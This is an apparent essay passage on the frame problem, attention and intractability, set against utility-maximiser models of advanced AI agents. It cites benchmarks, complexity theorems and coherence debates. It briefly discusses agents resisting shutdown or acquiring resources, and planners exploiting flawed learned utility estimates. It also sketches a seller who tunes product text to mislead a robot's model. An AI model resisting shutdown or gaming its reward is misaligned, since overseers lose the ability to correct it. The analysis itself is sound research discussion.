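AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 specialised processors were generating games during those hours. It used only four processors in the match, so the processor time used to generate the training games would have been enough for about 300,000 match moves. Counting the positions searched also understates AlphaZero's work during a game, because its large neural network needs far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish's method does.

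The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a complete list of states and actions, along with the exact effect of every move, so nothing outside the game could matter. A household robot has no complete list of the states it could encounter, the actions it could take or their effects.

### Attention as learned relevance

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn to predict text and can act as agents when developers let them use other programs. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's context is all the text it can currently read, including its instructions, any documents and what it has written so far.

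Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, determines how much each token in the context influences the processing of the current one. The network computes a list of numbers q, the query, for the current token, and two lists for each token i in the context, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then calculates

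αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here q·kᵢ measures how well the query matches the key, and d is the number of entries in each. The weights αᵢ are all positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, so no programmer has to write down what is relevant to what.

Suppose the household robot uses a language model to decide where to put the blue cup. After division by √d, the scores are 3 for the grandson, 2 for Thursday, and 0 for the lamp and the kettle. The grandson then gets 68% of the weight, Thursday 25%, and the lamp and the kettle 3% each.

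Fodor pointed out that a symbol's relevance depends on more than the symbol itself. The same is true of an attention score, which depends on the query as well as the key. A network can therefore give the cat in the hall a high weight when the robot is carrying soup and a low weight otherwise. Like Dennett's R2D1, the network processes everything in its context, but it scores each item with a short multiplication instead of a chain of deductions. A transformer also has many layers of attention, so one layer can connect Thursday with the grandson's visits, and a later one can connect his visit today with the cup. This lets the network combine facts without testing every combination, but it isn't guaranteed to find all the combinations that matter.

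Long contexts can dilute attention, and they require more computation. Irrelevant tokens never get a weight of exactly zero, so their weights can add up. If the robot's context contains another 1,000 tokens with a score of 0, the grandson's weight falls from 68% to 2%. Raising his score from 3 to 10 would increase it to 96%, but training has to produce that larger gap. Computation grows because the standard design compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. This quadratic growth is much milder than a combinatorial explosion, but it still limits how much an agent can read.

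### Facts outside the context

Attention can only weigh what is in the context. The network's parameters also store a great deal from training, but not what happened in the house this morning, so something else has to bring those facts into the context.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on which parts of a text it is given. On one set of simple questions about short texts, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 1.0 to 0.4 when the text was cut to a quarter of its length, but stayed at 1.0 when the shortened text kept the facts needed for the answer. The researchers could keep the right facts because they already knew the answers, whereas an agent has to choose what to read without knowing them.

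*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 327 tasks for an online shop, such as finding the status of a refund. Each task needed at least five different tools (small programs that look something up) from a set of 1,665. An agent could use only the tools it found by describing what it wanted, and each search returned at most 30. GPT-5.4 completed 52% of the tasks. When the researchers replaced useful tools with faulty or misleading ones and left only the longest way to the answer, it completed 11%.

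Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. In one example, a tool that should return the status of a refund returns the word "tuna". An agent that detects the absurdity has reason to look elsewhere, but it would have none if the wrong answer were plausible.

### Putting the frame problem to language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the relevance problem directly. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, such as that a building could collapse at any moment, a light car has broken down in the street and the mimosa is in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. It also has to revise its plan to account for roadworks, a closed path and a further trip to a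 museum by train.

Each of 13 models answered five times. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with up to ten points each for qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine were open models with fewer than four billion parameters, and none averaged more than 28.

The marking is a serious weakness. GPT-4o marked its own answers along with the others, although it did not see the models' names, and nobody compared its marks with human ones. The test also leaves out most of the difficulty. The model is given ten facts and asked to sort them, whereas Dennett's robot had to work out that the bomb was worth thinking about. The test includes no map, so a marker can judge whether a route sounds sensible but not whether it leads to the library.

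Other researchers have tested narrower skills. Given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, a model should conclude that Tweety flies, even if it is also told that Tweety is a sparrow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best models of the Claude 3 generation usually handled such irrelevant facts well, while smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku scored about 75%. *ProRAC* (2025) examines how GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 reason about actions, and traces their mistakes to the frame problem (tracking what an action leaves unchanged), the ramification problem (inferring its indirect effects) and the qualification problem (checking its preconditions).

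### Adding irrelevant text

A better test of a filter is to add material that it should remove. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, did this with 11 existing sets of test questions and models from 2025. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Added text | Average over all 11 tests | Questions that require several documents | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
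| None | 77.8 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Unrelated conversation | 62.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Misleading text made to fit the question | 48.0 | 33.0 | 83.2 |

The model did fairly well at ignoring text that was obviously about something else. It was much worse at ignoring text that resembled the target text, except in mathematics, where it could work out the answer without relying on documents. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that when researchers gradually replaced harmless passages with misleading ones, the first 10% caused a disproportionate share of the errors.

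Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on text with distractions fell as models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Agents that could use tools did better than plain models on questions without distractions but worse on questions with them, partly because they relied on whatever the tools returned. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, did help. When the researchers rewarded it for correct answers, its average score with misleading text rose from 24.6 to 31.5, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for identifying the useful information.

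Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five small open models, the newest from 2024. In their running example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting an irrelevant sentence about computers in front lowers the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, which divides its odds against an unaffected alternative by ten. Falsely stating that the capital is Munich lowers the score only slightly more, by 2.6. In some parts of the network, attention shifted from the question to the irrelevant sentence, and those parts then contributed less support for the right answer. We would expect this if attention weights have to add up to 1. Blocking attention to the irrelevant text in about 1% of the attention units recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

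Newer models can handle much longer texts, but they still perform worse as length increases. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the scores of 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, fall as the context grows from 8,000 tokens to a million. Some models decline gradually, but Claude Opus 4.5 loses 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

### Planning as problems grow

Language models were very bad at planning until recently. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they have since updated, gave models 360 new planning problems of eight types and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The table compares two later models with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner:

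| Type of problem | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Rearranging stacks of blocks (45) | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Pushing boxes through a maze (45) | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Exploring with several rovers (45) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| All eight types (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 |

The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In the blocks world, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, a shortcut that makes it easy to find a reasonably good plan. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, is PSPACE-complete and has no such shortcut.

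Gemini may have reproduced some of these methods from its training data. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, it still identified four of the eight types of problem from their structure. But it did nearly as well as before on the other four, and its total fell only from 245 to 231. Conventional planners need much less computation. Scorpion Maidu runs on a single processor core and often finishes within seconds.

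In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro larger and larger block-stacking problems. In one series, each block it needed was in a different tower, so it could clear the towers one at a time. It solved some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while a conventional planner ran into trouble at about 25. The paper describes Gemini's plans as optimal whenever it succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for the series: a success rate of about 58%, but optimal plans for only 21% of the problems. When two of the required blocks were in the same tower, so that the order of moves mattered more, valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary.

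Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan. If 100 required blocks each have three others on top, the shortest plan takes 798 steps, and the model needs about 37,500 tokens. At the same rate, the row of 40 switches would take about 50 trillion tokens.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than most of these tests involve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this at at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

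The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the relevance problem. Agents play unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the goals and rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best language model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference suggests that what an agent keeps in its context can matter as much as how it reasons.

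These results make it hard to argue that a designer must supply an agent's list of relevant facts. An agent that examined everything would not finish a 16-hour task, and one that often missed important facts would fail it. But a model that succeeds half the time may still overlook something important in many of its failures. We also can't tell from the scores why a model succeeded. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a test of multi-step reasoning, 14.5% of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning.

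Miracchi thought in 2020 that AI systems were brittle and highly specialised because they responded only to the form of symbols. Models that learn unfamiliar games are evidence against this view of what such systems can do, though misleading text still makes some of them fail. Test scores cannot settle whether these models understand what anything means.

Tests of this kind also cannot measure how often agents miss facts that no person has thought of either, because whoever sets a test has to know what a successful answer looks like. The doctors in Panama, for example, could not have set a question about the bowls under the hospital beds.

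### How writing things down helps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and the robot repeatedly swaps two of them. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, in which to work out where each cup is after 1,000 swaps. Such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of simple components. Most experts believe that tracking the cups is not one of these problems. A model that writes down the new order after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

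Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how much these intermediate steps add. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the model can still solve only problems that a program can solve using logarithmic memory. If it grows in proportion to input length, some transformer can track the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result for the case where each input length may have its own network. These networks can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can, including everything in P and some problems outside it.

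Both results concern what a transformer could do with the right settings, and training may not find those settings. They also explain why reasoning in writing is so useful, but it does not get around the hardness theorems. Each written step gives the model only a little more computing time, so a problem that needs exponential time needs exponentially many steps.

### Is learning itself intractable?

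In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. The engineer wants a program below a certain length whose behaviour fits the data slightly better than chance. They claim that no tractable method can reliably find such a program, even if one exists, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly.

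The proof starts from the known result that it is intractable to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. A tractable learning method would make this easy. We could run it on the data and test the program it produced on new examples, and the program would beat chance exactly when the data were predictable. So no tractable learning method exists.

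Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objecting that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The known result covers arbitrary data, including data constructed to hide the solution of a hard puzzle, but the engineer only has to learn from data on human behaviour. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that learning is still hard for data that fit the definition. They would also have to account for the fact that every real learning system finds some patterns more easily than others, and these may be the patterns in human behaviour.

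Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so it would equally show that no program can learn to recognise handwritten digits, which programs have done for decades. The theorem does rule out a fast method that learns every learnable pattern. Some human abilities may still be intractable to learn from data, but showing this would require an argument about those abilities.

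### Why high scores do not contradict the theorems

If the usual assumptions about complexity classes hold, every fast program for a hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. Corrêa and colleagues tested only finitely many, as any test must, so even a perfect score could not contradict the theorems.

The failures can also be so rare that an agent seldom meets one. A program that fails on one in a million 100-bit descriptions fails on about 10²⁴ of them, but a robot that met 1,000 random descriptions a day would meet one of those only about once every three years.

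Real inputs are not random, which can help or hurt the agent. Training adapts a system to the kinds of problem in its training data, so if the robot's home resembles those data, the robot may never meet a case it cannot handle. But if its surroundings change, or somebody looks for its weaknesses, rare failures can become common. A shop that wanted to sell the owner more cups could try thousands of product descriptions on a copy of the robot's model and publish the one that misled it most often.

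## Does intractability tell against treating advanced agents as utility maximisers?

Researchers who study the risks of AI often model advanced agents, such as future systems far more capable than people, as utility maximisers. The hardness results suggest an argument against doing so:

1. Exactly maximising a rich utility function is intractable.
2. Every real agent has limited time and memory.
3. So no real agent exactly maximises a rich utility function.
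4. So the utility-maximiser model misdescribes advanced agents.

The third claim follows from the first two if a "rich" utility function is one that can give the agent problems hard enough to exhaust its resources. A faster computer might let the household robot handle 60 facts instead of 40, but the robot will still run out of time at some larger number.

To support the fourth claim, a critic must also show that real agents depart from exact maximisation in ways that spoil the predictions people want from the model. Astronomers predict orbits well by treating planets as points, although no planet is a single point. Similarly, someone playing chess against AlphaZero can safely predict that they will lose by assuming only that the program pursues victory effectively, not that it always finds the best move.

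### Pressure towards coherence

The usual reason to expect advanced agents to resemble maximisers is that inconsistency is wasteful. Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher, argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and would try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In a talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he explained that others can exploit an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. For example, such an agent might pay a cent for each of a series of swaps and end up with what it started with. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that any irrationality gives a system an opportunity to improve itself. It also treats computation as a resource the system must allocate, like hardware and storage, so Omohundro was not assuming that computation is unlimited.

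Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, argues that we should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in the behaviour of a sufficiently optimised agent. If people can easily see an inconsistency, and a better alternative takes little computation to find, then a strong enough process of optimisation should already have found that alternative. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes some mistakes that a beginner can't point out.

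This claim is compatible with every hardness theorem because it concerns only inconsistencies that are easy to find. It also depends on the agent having gone through strong, general optimisation. Yudkowsky thought there was a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have done so. One exception would be a system that became powerful because somebody ran a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computers and prevented it from improving itself.

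*AI prediction case study 5* objects that Omohundro's conclusion does not follow even if inconsistent agents can be exploited. Real agents can only approximate rationality, as Omohundro accepted, so an agent that tries to become a maximiser gets only some of the benefits. Whether the attempt is worth it depends on how large those benefits are and how much effort they take.

### What do the theorems prove?

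The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems these arguments rely on don't exist. He defined a coherence theorem as a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better by the agent's own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't meet this definition, because it establishes only which preferences a utility function can represent, not what happens to agents with other preferences.

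Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose it owns a painting and has no preference between the painting and a violin. It also has no preference between the violin and the same painting with a scratch, but it prefers the clean painting to the scratched one. No utility function fits these preferences, because any function that gave the violin the same utility as the clean painting would have to rank the violin above the scratched painting.

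An agent with incomplete preferences might swap a painting for a violin, and then swap the violin for a scratched version of the painting. It can avoid this loss, and keep its incomplete preferences, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that Thornley's definition is too narrow, and that theorems linking sensible behaviour to some degree of coherence are still informative. They can also point out that, after swapping the painting for the violin, his agent acts as if it preferred the violin to the scratched painting. Its behaviour may therefore look more like a maximiser's as it makes more choices. However, the standard theorems do not establish this claim about how such agents develop over time.

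Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, raised a different problem in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if we give a utility of 1 to every history in which it always twitches and 0 to every other history.

Shah's point refutes the claim that no real agent can maximise a utility function, since an agent that only twitches can maximise one without planning. But it also means that we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. To predict that an advanced agent will acquire resources or resist being switched off, we need a further assumption about what it wants.

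The theorems also ignore the computation needed to be coherent. Suppose an agent sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the 10³⁰th decimal digit of √2 is 7. Arithmetic determines the digit, so the standard axioms require the agent to assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to its being 7. If the agent assigns 10%, it violates them. But to make a sure profit, an exploiter would have to calculate the digit, which nobody can do. The agent loses nothing by being incoherent here, and could waste vast resources trying to correct itself.

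Exploiters can therefore push an agent towards coherence only as far as their computing power lets them find ways to exploit it. But an agent can lose out without any exploiter. John bought a coffee and a newspaper every morning because he had not realised that he could afford a car, and he was worse off although nobody had set out to cheat him. Such losses give an agent a reason to improve but no indication of where to look.

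### Consistent choices that are easy to make

The economist Federico Echenique and the computer scientists Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that a consumer's consistent purchases always fit some utility function that is easy to maximise.

To see how this is possible, suppose a consumer has $6 a week for tea and coffee:

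| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | What the consumer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 4 tea, 1 coffee |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 1 tea, 4 coffee |

We can give each bundle a utility equal to its cost at whichever week's prices make it cheaper:

U(t, c) = min(t + 2c, 2t + c)

Both purchases have a utility of 6. No bundle the consumer could afford in either week has a higher utility, because a bundle's utility never exceeds its cost. So the consumer behaves exactly like a maximiser of U. U is also easy to maximise at any other prices. If the goods can be bought in any quantity, linear programming, a standard method, finds the best bundle quickly. The consumer's real preferences might be far more complicated, but we could not tell that from these purchases.

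The theorem applies only to consistent purchases. Suppose the consumer had bought three coffees in week 1 and three teas in week 2. In each week, the other week's bundle would have cost only $3, so the consumer could have bought it and had money left for more. If more is always better, no utility function fits both choices. Without some such assumption, any purchases would fit a consumer who is indifferent between everything, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out.

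Given this result, a proof that some utility function is hard to maximise does not show that an agent isn't a utility maximiser, because the agent's behaviour may still fit an easier one. But the theorem covers only a finite list of past purchases made without risk. A function that fits two weeks of purchases may not fit the third week's, so it is a poor guide to what an advanced agent will do in a new situation.

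### When consistency gets in the way

The answer changes if the agent faces risk and needs a rule that covers every set of options. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considered agents that make many choices at once, such as an investor with many possible investments. He proved that if P differs from NP and the order of the investments does not matter, maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function is a sum with a separate term for each investment. An investor who cares only about total income therefore could not maximise expected utility quickly without ignoring risk.

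If different choices play different roles, an agent can still optimise quickly when some of them interact, but only if few depend on one another. For example, someone deciding where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat can plan the purchases separately for each location and then choose the location.

Most agents care about more interactions than this. Suppose an investor wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income, so extra dollars count for less when she already has many. There are 98 investments and 100 equally likely futures. Each investment comes in two versions. The "spread" version pays $1 in a single future, which is different for each investment. The "bunched" version of every investment pays $1 in each of the last two futures.

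| How the investor chooses | Income | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each investment separately | $98 in 2 futures, nothing in 98 | 0.20 |
| Go through them in order, counting income from earlier choices | $1 in 99 futures, nothing in 1 | 0.99 |

Each bunched version looks better on its own because it is twice as likely to pay. An investor who goes through the list in order chooses the bunched version of the first investment, notices that the last two futures now have some income, and chooses the spread version of all the others.

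Camara proved that, for goals like this one, the step-by-step method always achieves at least half the best possible result. But its choices violate the expected utility axioms, so no utility function represents them. He also proved, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no fast method satisfying the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of choices grows.

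Camara's cases are a serious problem for the coherence argument. Omohundro expected pressure for better results to make agents more consistent, but in these cases an agent with limited time does better by its own standards if it is willing to look inconsistent.

A defender could object that these guarantees concern the worst case, which an agent may never meet. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop the algorithm after a minute and guess if it has no answer. That may be perfectly reasonable, but it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that economists should relax their definition of rationality. His reply supports the third step of the argument from intractability more than the fourth, since "maximiser" could still be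 a very good description of an agent that is right 99% of the time.

### Agents smaller than their world

Some researchers have tried to replace the perfect maximiser with a theory that has limits built in. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the problem as one of embedded agency. AIXI is outside the world it reasons about, like someone playing a video game, and is too complex to appear in any of its own hypotheses. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. The household robot cannot in general store a complete description of the house, because that description would have to include everything in the robot's own memory as well as everything else. The robot must also reason about actions that change its own parts, and about successors that may be more intelligent than it is.

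Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, deals with an embedded agent's uncertainty about mathematics. Each day it sets market prices for tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and these prices serve as its probabilities. It must set them so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

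Suppose a market sells a ticket for each of a long series of digits of √2, and each ticket pays $1 if its digit is 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and tickets trade at 30 cents, a trader can gain about 20 cents on average by selling each one. If prices stayed there, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the market must eventually lower them. If no fast strategy can predict the digits any better, prices settle near 10 cents. The agent in the earlier example, which charged 10 cents for such a ticket, was therefore reasonable by this standard.

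"Logical Induction" proves that a program can set prices in this way, but the program is far too slow to use. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so the prices may be badly wrong for any finite length of time.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023), extends the approach from beliefs to choices. An agent faces a series of decisions and has hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. The agent must not keep overestimating its own rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of its predictions.

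Suppose the robot expects to earn 8 by taking the tea along its usual route, but one of its hypotheses is that going through the hall will earn 9. The robot has to try the hall from time to time. If it averages only 6 there, it can keep using its usual route. It never needs to list every possible outcome or work out which route is best. But the theory suits repeated decisions where mistakes are tolerable, and it gives little help with a decision the agent makes only once.

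The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme addresses irreversible mistakes, which she calls traps. An agent that explores by trial and error may fall into a trap, but one that never explores may learn nothing. Once traps are possible, finding the best policy given the agent's beliefs becomes intractable, even with only a few simple worlds to consider. To help agents cope with worlds too complex for any of their hypotheses, Kosoy also lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The robot could assume that the lights follow a timetable and that the cat might do anything, and then choose the policy with the best expected utility in the worst case.

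Kosoy has also proposed a way to distinguish agents from Shah's twitching robot. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it pursues some short utility function so well that any program doing equally well must be longer than the function. The robot doesn't qualify, because the program "always twitch" is as short as the utility function it maximises. A strong chess program seems to qualify, because the goal of winning at chess is much shorter to describe than a way of winning.

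But with unlimited computing time, a very short program can win at chess by searching every line of play. Kosoy recognises that the measure works only if it also counts the time a program takes. On this view, saying that an agent is pursuing a utility function is informative partly because maximising one is difficult.

### Learned and approximate values

Some critics think even these theories start from the wrong kind of agent. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that neither people nor animals have a single fixed goal that governs everything they do, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems with one. If so, much of the theory of ideal agents may not apply to powerful systems.

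Nobody knows how to write down a utility function for everything in the world, so developers instead use examples to train a system to estimate how good outcomes are. Some estimates will be wrong, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that the system overrates. Suppose the system greatly overrates one plan in 1,000. If the planner considers ten random plans, the chance that at least one is overrated is about 1%. If it considers 5,000, the chance is over 99%. So an agent with a learned utility function may do worse by its designer's standards as it gets closer to exact maximisation.

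It may also be impossible to tell what an approximate maximiser is trying to maximise. If the household robot takes the short route through the hall and breaks a cup, it might care more about speed than about cups, or it might care about cups but have stopped planning too soon. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same observations but divides the agent into different parts.

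There is some evidence that training makes systems more consistent. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models had fewer circular preferences and that utility functions fitted their choices better. We would expect this if agents are under some pressure towards coherence, and AI Impacts' *Agency* suggests that any agent with preferences probably is. But the researchers gave the models two outcomes at a time, and a model that answers such questions consistently may still act inconsistently when it has to find the options itself.

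### Why study agents with unlimited computing power?

The best defence of idealised models is that it is hard to approximate something nobody has defined. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. No computer could run this program, but it defined what practical programs should approximate. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched as far as it could and estimated the value of the positions it reached.

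Studying agents with unlimited computing power can also reveal problems that faster computers would not solve. If such an agent would still resist being switched off, a lack of computing power does not explain the resistance.

An agent with unlimited computing power does not need to work out which facts are relevant, because it can examine them all. A theory of such an agent can define the decision that a limited agent should approximate, but it does not help Dennett's robot find the relevant fact about the bomb before it loses the battery.
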